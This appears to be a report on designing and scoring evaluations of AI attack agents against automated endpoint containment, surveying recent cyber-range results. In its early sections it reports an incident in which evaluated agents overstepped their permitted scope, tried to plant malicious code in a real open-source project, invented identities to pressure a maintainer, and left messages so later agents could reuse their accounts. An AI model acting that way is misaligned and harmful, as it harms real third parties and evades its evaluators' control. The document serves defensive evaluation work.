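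NodeZero is a commercial tool built to stay within an agreed target. A frontier model may be less predictable, and a connection the product needs could also let an attack agent out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what agents did with such a connection in July 2026. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

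In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. A maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

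The agents used the access the evaluators had given them and hadn't broken out of their virtual machines. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring.

One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. This carry-over on the attacker's side matters especially for tests against automated response. Even if an evaluator restored every machine and closed every alert, the next agent could still pick up where the last one stopped.

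The other concerns impossible tasks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep such limits, though some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Automated response can make a task impossible partway through by isolating the only machine from which the agent could reach the database. Evaluators of defended ranges should expect this often and give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck.

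AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and review how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes. The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime and could now resume most of its work.

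An evaluator of a cloud-connected product has roughly these options:

| Connection | What the test includes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocking by the software on each machine | No containment that depends on the vendor's cloud |
| Only the addresses that the product needs | Blocking and automatic containment | An agent may misuse the permitted connection |
| Open internet | Everything, with the tools a real attacker could download | The agent can reach strangers |

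The middle option suits most tests of automated response. The control program and its connection to the model stay outside the range and only pass commands in. All traffic leaving the range goes through a filter that the agent can't administer. The filter allows traffic to the product's own addresses, blocks everything else and alerts a person each time it blocks something. The evaluator puts any tools the agent may need on a server inside the range beforehand, which removes AISI's original reason for granting open access.

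This arrangement still carries some risk, because an agent that takes over a managed machine also gains that machine's permitted connection. The list of permitted destinations therefore has to be narrow. If the evaluator allows a whole cloud provider because the vendor's service runs there, the agent could reach thousands of other customers' systems. The customer account with the security vendor is also a real account on a live service, and the agent might steal an administrator's login. The account should be used only for the test and have no link to the evaluator's staff, email or files.

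An instruction to stay inside the range is worth including. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or deceiving people. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, cautions in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke.

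The rehearsal should take place with the security product active. If Defender has isolated a machine, a stop command sent over the network may not reach it, and the agent's program could keep running. Switching the virtual machine off from the host avoids this problem.

### Simulating a working day

The lab had no users, so nobody opened email, browsed the web or saved a spreadsheet. This saved effort but made the lab unlike a real office, and Prinos and Brush list the presence of users among the conditions that could change their results.

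An empty network could favour either side. The attack may stand out more because there is little other activity. But some detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, and a machine that nobody uses has hardly any normal behaviour to compare against. The attacker may also find fewer credentials to steal. On a network in use, a technician who logs in to a PC to fix a printer can leave credentials in its memory, and an agent that arrives an hour later may find them.

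The evaluator can create some of this activity with scripts. Simulated clerks log in at about nine, open shared documents and email each other, with some variation in timing. A simulated technician connects to several servers and runs maintenance commands, and a backup account copies files at night. The technician and the backup account matter most because their work looks most like an attack. Simulating 50 clerks and no technician would add a lot of activity without making it much harder for the product to distinguish attacks from normal work.

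The scripts should start several days before the first attack so that the product has some ordinary activity to compare the attack with. They should also follow the same timetable in every run and in the control arm. Otherwise an agent might succeed in one run only because the technician logged in early. Restoring the machines between runs will erase part of their activity history, though the vendor's cloud may keep its own copy. An hour or two of simulated work before each attack would at least keep the agent from starting on freshly restarted machines.

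The same scripts supply the legitimate accounts the evaluator needs to count mistaken containments. They are only a rough substitute for staff, however. They don't reproduce forgotten passwords, unusual software installations or calls to the help desk when a file won't open, and a product may learn their regular patterns more easily than a person's. To see how much the scripted activity matters, the evaluator can repeat a few runs with the scripts switched off. If the product contains the agent at about the same point either way, simpler runs may be good enough for the rest of the campaign.

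### Getting permission

A licence to use a security product doesn't necessarily allow the customer to attack it with an AI agent or publish the results. The cloud host and the model's developer may have their own conditions, particularly if the developer has to switch off safety filters for the test. It is best to agree on all these terms in writing before building the range, including the right to publish an unflattering result.

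Asking permission may affect the test, because a vendor that knows the date could adjust the product beforehand or watch the runs. The evaluator can ask for a three-month period without saying which week the test will take place, though the vendor could still notice the attacks because the records are stored in its cloud. Some customers also pay for a service in which the vendor's analysts respond to threats. These analysts might mistake the test for a real intrusion and intervene, and the evaluator would then be measuring people as well as software. The agreement should state whether the analysts may intervene and ask them to log any intervention.

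The vendor can give permission only for its own systems. In AISI's case, the agents acted on GitHub, a developer platform that had not agreed to take part. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI then had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

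## Working out what stopped the agent and scoring the run

When an agent fails to copy a database, automatic containment may have disabled its account, or the agent may have typed the wrong password. The login fails in both cases, but an evaluator who counts both as wins for the defence gives the product credit for the agent's mistakes.

Such mistakes are common. In *Autonomous Adversary*, a study for Canada's AI Safety Institute, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had five language models attack a Windows practice network. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on one search for passwords and found none, then carried on as if it had administrator access. It tried an old password on a new machine, but the password was wrong there, and the run ended short of its objective. An evaluator can tell a wrong password from a disabled account only by checking the machine's own log, where Windows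 records why a login failed.

### The outcomes a run can have

The table lists ten outcomes and the evidence for each. With automation on, every outcome that begins "Reached objective" is a pass.

| Outcome | Agent's transcript | Machines' own logs | Product's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached objective, no alert | The agent copies the data | Confirm the copy | No alert matches the attack, and the product was working |
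| Reached objective, alerts but no action | The agent copies the data | Confirm the copy | Alerts, but no block or containment |
| Reached objective before containment took effect | The copy finishes, then access fails | Refused logins only after the copy | Containment of the account or machine in use |
| Reached objective by another route after containment | Access fails, and the agent changes account or machine | One account refused, another accepted | Containment of the first account only, or of the second too late |
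| Stopped by containment | Access fails and the agent makes no more progress | Refused logins or a cut connection | Containment that stays in force to the end |
| Stopped by a single block | One step fails and the agent finds no alternative | The program fails to start or stops early | A block on that machine that matches the step |
| Agent's own error | A bad command, a false belief or an early surrender | Ordinary errors | Nothing that explains the failure |
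| Refusal | The model declines to continue | No further activity | Nothing that explains the failure |
| Out of budget | The agent is still making progress at the limit | Normal activity | Nothing that explains the delay |
| Range fault | Timeouts or missing machines | A crash or a wrong setting | No isolation of the missing machine |

Because Defender's records can be late or missing, no label should depend on the product's records alone.

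Some runs fit several rows. A workable rule is to label the run by whatever closed the agent's last usable route. Suppose a rule blocks a password stealer at minute 5, the agent finds another password, and the product contains that account at minute 20. The agent then repeats the same useless login until its budget runs out at minute 60. The budget ended the run, but the agent had made no progress for 40 minutes, so "stopped by containment" is the better label.

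An "unclear" label also helps. NodeZero's log has an equivalent, as it marks each action as a success, a failure or unknown.

### Telling similar endings apart

A run without alerts counts as unnoticed only if the product was working. If a reference attack run that morning raised an alert and the agent's attack didn't, the agent probably went unnoticed. If neither raised one, the evaluator should check for a missing licence or a broken sensor before scoring the run.

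"Access denied" messages are also ambiguous. In Mamun and colleagues' tests, one set-up task took the agents four attempts. Early attempts failed because the commands were malformed, and then Windows denied access because the agents lacked the right privileges. Someone reading only the transcript could easily have blamed the security product for that refusal.

If the records don't make clear why a step failed, the evaluator can restore the range to a point just before that step and repeat the command with automated response turned off. If the command now works, the product probably stopped it the first time. If it fails again, the problem was probably in the command itself.

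Faults in the test range need particular care because evaluators usually discard and repeat the runs they affect. A file server that stops responding may have crashed, or the product may have isolated it. If the evaluator mistakes an isolation for a crash, the results will omit one of the product's successes.

Faults can also occur outside the range. In Mamun and colleagues' study, the service hosting DeepSeek's model repeatedly rejected requests, which helps explain why the study has no fully autonomous result for that model.

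Other faults help the attacker. Zorz reports that in AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, a router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. An evaluator should flag successes that may have depended on a fault like this and, if possible, fix the fault and rerun the test.

If the agent stops because its model refused the task, that result depends on the model and its instructions and can't be used to judge the defence. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models as attackers. OpenAI's general model declined when the instructions called for stealth, but a version tuned for security work carried out the same task.

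Booz Allen scored its models from the transcript, network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, rather than relying on the models' own claims of success. Mamun and colleagues used the attacker's underlying model to judge each task as well. This judge sometimes rejected finished tasks or accepted unfinished ones. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand against the logs, but only for runs that followed an expert's plan. A model can do the first sorting, but a person should check any run whose label would change the success count.

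### Why a control arm is necessary

Suppose two agents each reach their objective in 45% of runs with automation on. With automation off, agent A succeeds in 90% of runs and agent B in 50%. The product halves A's success rate but barely affects B's, since B mostly fails through its own mistakes. If B's developer fixed those mistakes, B might become more dangerous than A against this product.

The control arm supplies the missing figure. The effect of automation is:

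effect = success rate in the control arm − success rate with automation on

For A, the effect is 45 percentage points, and for B it is 5.

The two arms should differ only in whether automated response is on. The agent needs the same starting account, instructions, control program and budget in both. The security product should stay installed in the control arm and keep raising alerts, because an agent that notices it may behave more cautiously. Removing it would mix the effect of that caution with the effect of containment.

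In a Defender range, the evaluator can exempt the machines from automated response and put the blocking rules in log-only mode. These runs supplement the realistic ones but can't replace them. Prinos and Brush also recommend switching components off separately. A third arm, with the rules blocking but containment off, would show how much each part contributes.

If a rule in log-only mode records 40 attempts, enforcing it wouldn't necessarily have produced 40 blocks, because the agent might have changed its approach after the first one.

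Here is an invented result for agent A, with 20 runs in each arm:

| Outcome | Automation off | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Reached objective, no alert | 1 | 1 |
| Reached objective, alerts but no action | 17 | 2 |
| Reached objective before containment took effect | 0 | 2 |
| Reached objective by another route after containment | 0 | 4 |
| Stopped by containment | 0 | 7 |
| Stopped by a single block | 0 | 1 |
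| Agent's own error | 1 | 2 |
| Out of budget | 1 | 1 |
| **Total successes** | **18 of 20** | **9 of 20** |

The product contained something in 13 of the 20 automated runs, but the agent still succeeded in six of those. Reporting only the number of containments would make the defence look much better than it was.

Eight runs were labeled as stopped by the product, but successes fell by nine. The extra failure was labeled an agent error. It may be chance, but automation can also cause errors and delays indirectly, for example when an agent loses an account, becomes confused and types nonsense. The comparison between arms includes these indirect effects, even when a run's label doesn't. One or two of the eight stopped runs might have failed anyway, since the agent failed twice in 20 runs when nothing was blocking it.

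Runs that end in an error, a refusal or an exhausted budget should stay in the total for both arms. The evaluator can repeat runs affected by range faults, but only under a rule written before the test. Without that rule, the evaluator may be tempted to blame a range fault for any awkward result.

### How much could be chance

Twenty runs per arm leave a lot of room for luck. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, and each arm has n runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect is:

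(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For agent A:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.45 ± 0.25

The product therefore lowers the agent's success rate by between about 20 and 70 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for small samples, and Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for them, gives about 16 to 65. Automation clearly helps in this example, but the test can't show whether it prevents most successful attacks or only a minority.

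Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. With 80 runs per arm and the same rates, the interval would be roughly 32 to 58 points. If each run and its clean-up take three hours, those 160 runs would occupy one range for 20 days.

The rough formula doesn't work when an agent succeeds in every run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Putting 100% into the formula gives an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that 12 runs are enough to know the agent's success rate exactly.

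An exact method instead looks for the lowest true success rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with 12 successes in a row. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit satisfies:

p¹² = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.74

A model that fails about one time in four could therefore still produce this perfect score. Likewise, an agent that a product stops 12 times out of 12 could still succeed against it up to 26% of the time.

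How faults are counted also affects this limit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Succeeding in 11 out of 11 runs gives a lower limit of 72% for the success rate. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the limit to 62%. Excluding the run is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers need to know that it happened.

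The 74% applies only to the configuration that AISI tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, and Constantin gives the test dates for GPT-6.2 Astra as 10 to 13 November. The interval accounts only for chance variation in those 12 runs. It doesn't provide a lower limit for the same model against another product, or against the same product after an update.

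### When runs aren't independent

These calculations assume that runs don't influence each other, but they can when they share a security product's cloud account. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, leftover alerts led Defender to shut down several attacks in a row. Treating each shutdown as separate evidence of a strong defence would count the same cause several times.

Suppose agent A's 20 automated runs took place in four batches of five, with a full clean-up only between batches. Let r be the correlation between runs in the same batch, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always end the same way. With m runs in a batch, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of:

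1 + (m − 1) × r

If r is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 runs provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Even if the control runs stay independent, the interval for the effect of automation widens from 20–70 points to roughly 5–85.

Control runs can also affect later runs. The product still raises alerts with automation off, and those alerts could lead the product to contain the agent sooner in the next automated run. Alternating the two arms would then exaggerate the effect of automation, so the range needs a full clean-up after control runs too.

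Where clean-up can't remove the connection, the evaluator can include both arms in every batch, calculate the effect within each batch and treat the batch as the unit of analysis. Four batches then give only four results, so adding batches is better than making each one longer.

### Measuring speed, spread and mistakes

Success rates don't show how much the attacker did before the product reacted. A bank whose product contains an attacker after one laptop is compromised is better off than one whose product reacts after ten servers are compromised, even if neither loses its customer database.

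The clock for time to containment should start at the agent's first suspicious act, such as its first network scan, and the evaluator should define that act in advance. Microsoft's QNET figure counts from a later point, the first alert. The clock should stop when containment takes effect, which the evaluator can confirm from the machines' logs.

The score has to include runs in which the product never contains the agent. Suppose the product contains the agent after 3, 4 and 6 minutes in three runs and never does so in two others. The average for the three contained runs is just over four minutes, which leaves out the two worst results. The share of all runs with containment within 5, 15 and 60 minutes is more informative, and here it is 40%, 60% and 60%.

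If the model's provider responds slowly during a run, the agent does less before containment, even though neither the agent nor the product has changed. Reporting the number of commands the agent issued before containment, as well as the minutes elapsed, shows this difference.

When calculating the share of machines reached, the evaluator should count a machine only if the agent logged in or ran a command there. An agent that scans all 12 machines in a range and enters three has reached 25%. The evaluator can also count the steps towards the objective that the agent completed after containment. An agent that loses a technician's account and then opens two more servers as the backup user has completed two. Among stopped runs, the defence probably came closer to failing in one with several such steps than in one with none.

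A false containment occurs when the product cuts off an ordinary user whom the agent never touched. If the agent has stolen a technician's account, containing that account is correct even though the technician can no longer work, so these cases belong in a separate count.

Small counts of false containments can also be misleading. Twenty two-hour runs with 50 simulated staff give 2,000 user-hours. At a rate of one false containment in that time, a company with 1,000 employees would have four in every eight-hour day. Even a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 15 a day at that company. Running the staff scripts on days without attacks is an easy way to collect more data, and it shows how the product behaves when nothing is wrong.

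### Choices that change the score

A time limit alone can decide whether a run succeeds. Zorz reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. With a 40-hour limit, at most five of its 11 completed runs would have counted as successes, and its score would have fallen from 100% to 45% or less. According to Thesis9, AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

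Token limits matter in the same way. On AISI's undefended range The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. An evaluator can set a generous limit and report the success rate at several token counts. With automation on, though, a longer run also gives the product more time to detect the agent.

The evaluator must also decide whether an agent may start again after containment. If an agent succeeds in 45% of attempts, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. A second attempt against an alerted product isn't independent, so this calculation can't replace a test with real retries.

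"At least once" scores are hard to compare with averages because repeated attempts raise them. A model that succeeds in one attempt in five has an 89% chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten tries. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. Mamun and colleagues published only the best of several runs for each model and mode, and describe those results as an upper bound.

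Partial credit can also change an agent's score. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts, but on average it finished 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Partial credit helps separate agents that rarely reach the end, but it can also rank them wrongly. In Mamun and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 planned tasks. It failed to get the administrator's password but read the protected file by another route. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 in its best fully autonomous run and never showed that it had reached the target. Their scores of 95% and 80% look similar, although only Opus 4.5 achieved what an intruder would want.

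Booz Allen's stage scores have a similar problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored 34 for progress through an intrusion, but Flash got no further than initial access, while Qwen obtained credentials and Pro moved between machines.

Telling the agent which product it faces may help it plan, and a real intruder would often find out anyway. A general instruction to be stealthy has less predictable effects. It led one of Booz Allen's models to refuse. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to keep a low profile, but it still scanned and guessed passwords noisily, so they think their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. If the budget allows, the evaluator should run the test both with and without telling the agent the product's name, and report both results.

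It makes more sense to report alerts separately from the success rate than to deduct points for them, because automatic containment already penalises noise in a more realistic way. Some evaluators may want a deduction because AISI's earlier ranges let agents make unlimited noise. But if an agent earns one point for reaching the objective and loses a tenth of a point per alert, an agent that steals the database and sets off 12 alerts scores −0.2, which is lower than the zero it would score by doing nothing.

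The control program, which manages the agent's tools and memory, also needs to stay the same throughout a comparison. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet rivalled the much stronger Claude Mythos when Sonnet had such a program. If an evaluator improves the program halfway through, the agent tested later may score higher because of the upgrade.

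## What AI attackers have done so far against automated defences

In tests, AI agents have attacked networks with no defences, networks with automated endpoint protection and networks defended by another AI model. The success rates are hard to interpret without knowing who or what could respond during the attack. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, GPT-6.2 Astra reached its objective in all 12 runs, with security software active but nobody on duty.

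| Test | Attacker | Defences in place | What could respond during an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Nothing | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Three OpenAI models | Hardened set-up and endpoint protection | The endpoint protection, but no people or AI responders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |
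| Cyber Weapon Index (Booz Allen) | 18 models | A "live, defended" network | Not specified | One model succeeded reliably |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | One model | A second AI model | The AI defender | 0% to 55%, depending on the range |
| Defender XDR lab (Prinos and Brush) | NodeZero, which is not a frontier model | Defender XDR at full automation | Automatic containment | No success rate published |

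### The Last Ones: a network without defences

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI describes the range as a small, weakly defended company network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete the range, and that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

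A later version of Mythos finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten. Reports that this version "cleared" all of AISI's simulations therefore mean only that it solved each at least once. The improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If two equally able models each succeed 45% of the time, they will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

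AISI limited its conclusion to what it had tested, saying that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI also planned to build ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Eight months later, AISI reported on Zero Energy, which had endpoint protection but still no incident response.

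### Zero Energy: automated protection with nobody on duty

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", which generally means the designers work out how intruders are likely to attack and plan protections. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one they had overlooked.

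The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. It has three separate Windows directories, for corporate, management, and research and development systems. The agent started on its own Linux machine, with a connection to the network but no account in any of the directories. Its objective was to recover the scrambled password of the research directory's built-in administrator, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

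Zorz names several of the network's protections:

- single sign-on, which can leave staff with fewer separate passwords for an intruder to steal;
- a dedicated workstation for administrators, which helps keep their passwords off ordinary PCs;
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which is harder to forge or read;
- automated endpoint protection.

Of these, only endpoint protection reacts to an intruder, and the label alone doesn't establish that Zero Energy had auto-containment.

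Zero Energy probably didn't use Microsoft Defender's automatic containment, judging by one of AISI's caveats. AISI noted that most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, so a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. If Zero Energy had no cloud-based security tools, it can't have used Defender's containment, which depends on Microsoft's cloud.

The two newer models succeeded despite any action the endpoint protection took. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, so the harder network didn't require a larger token budget. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

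The models tested their own hypotheses about the network, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired tools when the ones they had didn't work. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

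### What a security team could have changed

The lack of a security team matters more in Zero Energy than in a short test. The agent finished the six-machine range from the first section in under half an hour, before many teams would have opened the alert, but even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. In Lemon's survey, 81% of respondents said they contain a confirmed threat, or establish its extent, in hours or less. Many teams would have had time to stop the agent if they had noticed it.

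An analyst could have cut off the agent long before it reached the research systems if the endpoint protection raised a serious alert in the second hour, but would have had little reason to act if it raised none in 15 hours. The time of the first serious alert in each run would therefore help show how much a security team could have changed the outcome.

The time of the attack also matters. If an attack started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and ran at the median pace, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish at about 9:30 on Saturday morning and GPT-6 Astra at about 12:30 on Sunday. A team that works only on weekdays would miss both attacks, so only automated response could interrupt them. Most of the security operations centres in Crowley's survey run around the clock, but many smaller firms may not have such a centre.

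### Advantages and disadvantages for the attacker

Some features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than AISI intended. The router error described in the previous section let the agent disguise its connections as internal ones, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how well they can break into one.

AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the range's virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes passwords held in memory harder to steal. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, so the machines were at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked in November. An agent could in principle have used a flaw that a company with current updates would already have fixed.

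GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed every time. These advantages may have raised all the scores, but they don't explain why the newer models did so much better.

The attack could also have been harder because the network was small and had no real users or old, forgotten systems, which are often the easiest targets in a real company. AISI thinks a better control program, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results.

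Anyone adding automatic containment to this range would first need to fix the router error. The agent started on its own machine, which probably had no security software, so a product like Defender could only make the managed machines block traffic from it. If the agent could make its traffic appear to come from elsewhere, the product might block the wrong machine, and the evaluator could mistake a fault in the range for a weakness in the product.

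### What "defended" meant in the Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, published in August 2026, averages a model's score for finding flaws in compiled software and its score for how far it gets through an intrusion into a Windows network. Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the intrusion, giving it an index of 80.

Only the intrusion score involves a defended network, and the overall ranking can obscure that score. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third overall, ahead of Muse Spark 1.1, because it was better at finding flaws. But Muse Spark achieved the intrusion's objective of full administrative control of the network, while Sol got only as far as moving between machines.

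Each model attacked both with and without stolen credentials, typing one command at a time on a real machine, with no extra software to help it plan or remember. With credentials, Mythos gained administrative control in every attempt, and three other models reached the objective in some runs. Without credentials, only Mythos succeeded. Booz Allen counts only Mythos as able to carry out a full intrusion.

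Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, infers that a model must succeed reliably to get full marks. Booz Allen has since published an addendum that adds newer models and replaces some of the original rankings. Sanabria reads the September update as also giving GPT-6 Astra full marks. By that reading, three more models succeed occasionally, including GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

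Booz Allen describes the network as "live" and "defended", but doesn't specify which defences could act or whether anyone was watching. The security logs and intrusion sensors it used for scoring can prove that an agent reached a server even if they did nothing to stop it. Sanabria found the method unclear and assumed there were no security controls or active defenders.

Most of the models failed to gain full control of the network, but without records of what the defences did, nobody can tell from the scores whether software stopped them or they couldn't work out how to continue. All but one of the models got into the network, and about two-thirds did so reliably without credentials, so its outer defences can't have been very strong. But a network that is easy to enter can still have software that contains an intruder's account a few minutes later.

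On automated response, Booz Allen reports that coordinated "counter-AI playbooks" cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own testing. It recommends using deception and other active measures to cause AI attackers to make mistakes and to buy time for containment. Booz Allen doesn't say which models attacked, how many runs it made or what counted as success. If the attackers succeeded 20 times without the playbooks, a reduction of more than 95% would mean no successes in the same number of runs with them. Booz Allen also sells technology to defence and security customers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is serious and that the remedy works.

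### Other tests of AI attackers

*Autonomous Adversary* tested AI agents on a Windows network with live endpoint protection. Claude Opus 4.5 still read the protected file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, but its failure began with its own mistakes. Mamun and colleagues published only the best runs, so their study can't show how often the protection would stop a capable agent.

In *AgentCyberRange*, agents set off decoys and warning signals that an automated product could have acted on. But the strongest attackers on Zero Energy are newer and may not make the same mistakes.

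Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%, on tests of whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, including recovering when a step fails. Recovery matters against automatic containment because an agent that loses an account has to find another way to continue. But recovering from a failed command may be much easier than recovering after a product has cut off the machine the agent was using. Irregular's other set of challenges has three kinds of task, one of which is evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the challenges at least once.

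### When another AI model defends the network

The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come closer to a contest, because the defender could change the network while the attacker was working. The attacker did much worse than on the undefended ranges. These experiments are the clearest comparison so far of the same kind of attack with and without an active defence.

It is less clear how much of the reduction came from responding to the attack. The defender had a half-hour head start on the professional-grade ranges, when it could change default passwords and close known flaws. Those changes alone may have stopped some attackers, without any response to the attack itself.

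Differences between ranges can cause the same confusion. If one range has a single route to the objective, through a web server with a known flaw, a defender that fixes the flaw stops every attack. In a range with five routes, the same defender might close three and still lose most of the time. Its record would look perfect in the first range and poor in the second, even though its skill hadn't changed.

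An evaluator could separate the effect of the defender's preparation from that of its response by giving the defender a head start in only half of the runs on each range. If the attacker does equally badly without the head start, the response probably accounts for most of the reduction in the attacker's success. If the attacker does nearly as well as on an undefended range, preparation was more important.

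Results with AI defenders also can't be used to predict how a vendor's product would perform. An AI model with administrative passwords can repair a server, change a password and try something else if the attacker returns. Microsoft Defender's automatic containment cuts off accounts and machines but leaves staff to fix the underlying flaw. But a vendor's product has detectors that its maker has tested on many customers' networks, whereas an AI defender may misread ordinary activity or, as in the PocketAgents trials, fail to submit a valid report.

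### The test that is missing

None of these tests measures how often a frontier model reaches its objective against a commercial product known to contain compromised accounts and machines automatically. Zero Energy or Booz Allen's network would count only if the defences turned out to include such a product. Vendors and AI developers may have run unpublished tests.

Prinos and Brush tested the kind of defence this report covers, but their attacker was not a frontier model. AISI's agents faced a commercial product on the institute's staging systems, but it only raised alerts.

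Zero Energy would be a good place to run the missing test because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds there every time. Containment's effect would be harder to measure on a network where the agent often failed without it. AISI could fix the router, install a product with automatic containment, and run the model 12 times with containment on and 12 with it off. At the earlier median, the 24 runs would cost about $4,000 in model use and take 370 hours of range time. AISI must have run several copies of the range at once before, since it completed GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs in four days.

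A test of that size could detect only a large effect. If the model still succeeded in all 12 runs without containment, it would have to succeed in seven or fewer with containment for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). A product that stopped three attacks in 12 might be worth having, but detecting an effect that small would take more runs.

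## Judging what a pass or a failure shows

Agent A, the invented agent from the scoring example, reached its objective in nine of 20 runs with automation on, but those nine successes support different claims. Someone who sees only the 45% success rate can't tell whether the agent was quiet, fast or resourceful, or whether the product had a gap.

### What a success supports

A run without alerts may mean that the agent worked quietly or that the product has no detector for what the agent did. The second explanation is plausible because Virkud and colleagues found rules for only about half of the catalogued attack techniques. To find out, the evaluator can restore the range and have a script carry out the same steps as crudely as possible, for example by reading 600 files in a minute if the agent read six in an hour. If the script sets off alerts, the agent's restraint probably explains why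 its own run did not. If the product misses the script too, a clumsy attacker would also have succeeded, and the run is better evidence about the product than about the model.

A model that reaches its objective more often isn't necessarily better at evasion. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although Astra's average on complete attacks was more than twice Sol's.

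When the product raises alerts but takes no action, its confidence score probably stayed below the threshold for containment. An organisation that relied on the product alone would have lost its data, but one with analysts might have stopped the attack, depending on how much the alerts stood out. At the low end of the daily alert volumes Yang and colleagues measured, an agent's 12 alerts would arrive among 24,000 others. To test this without staffing the range, the evaluator can give analysts the run's alerts mixed with a day of ordinary ones, without saying which are which, and record whether and when they would have acted.

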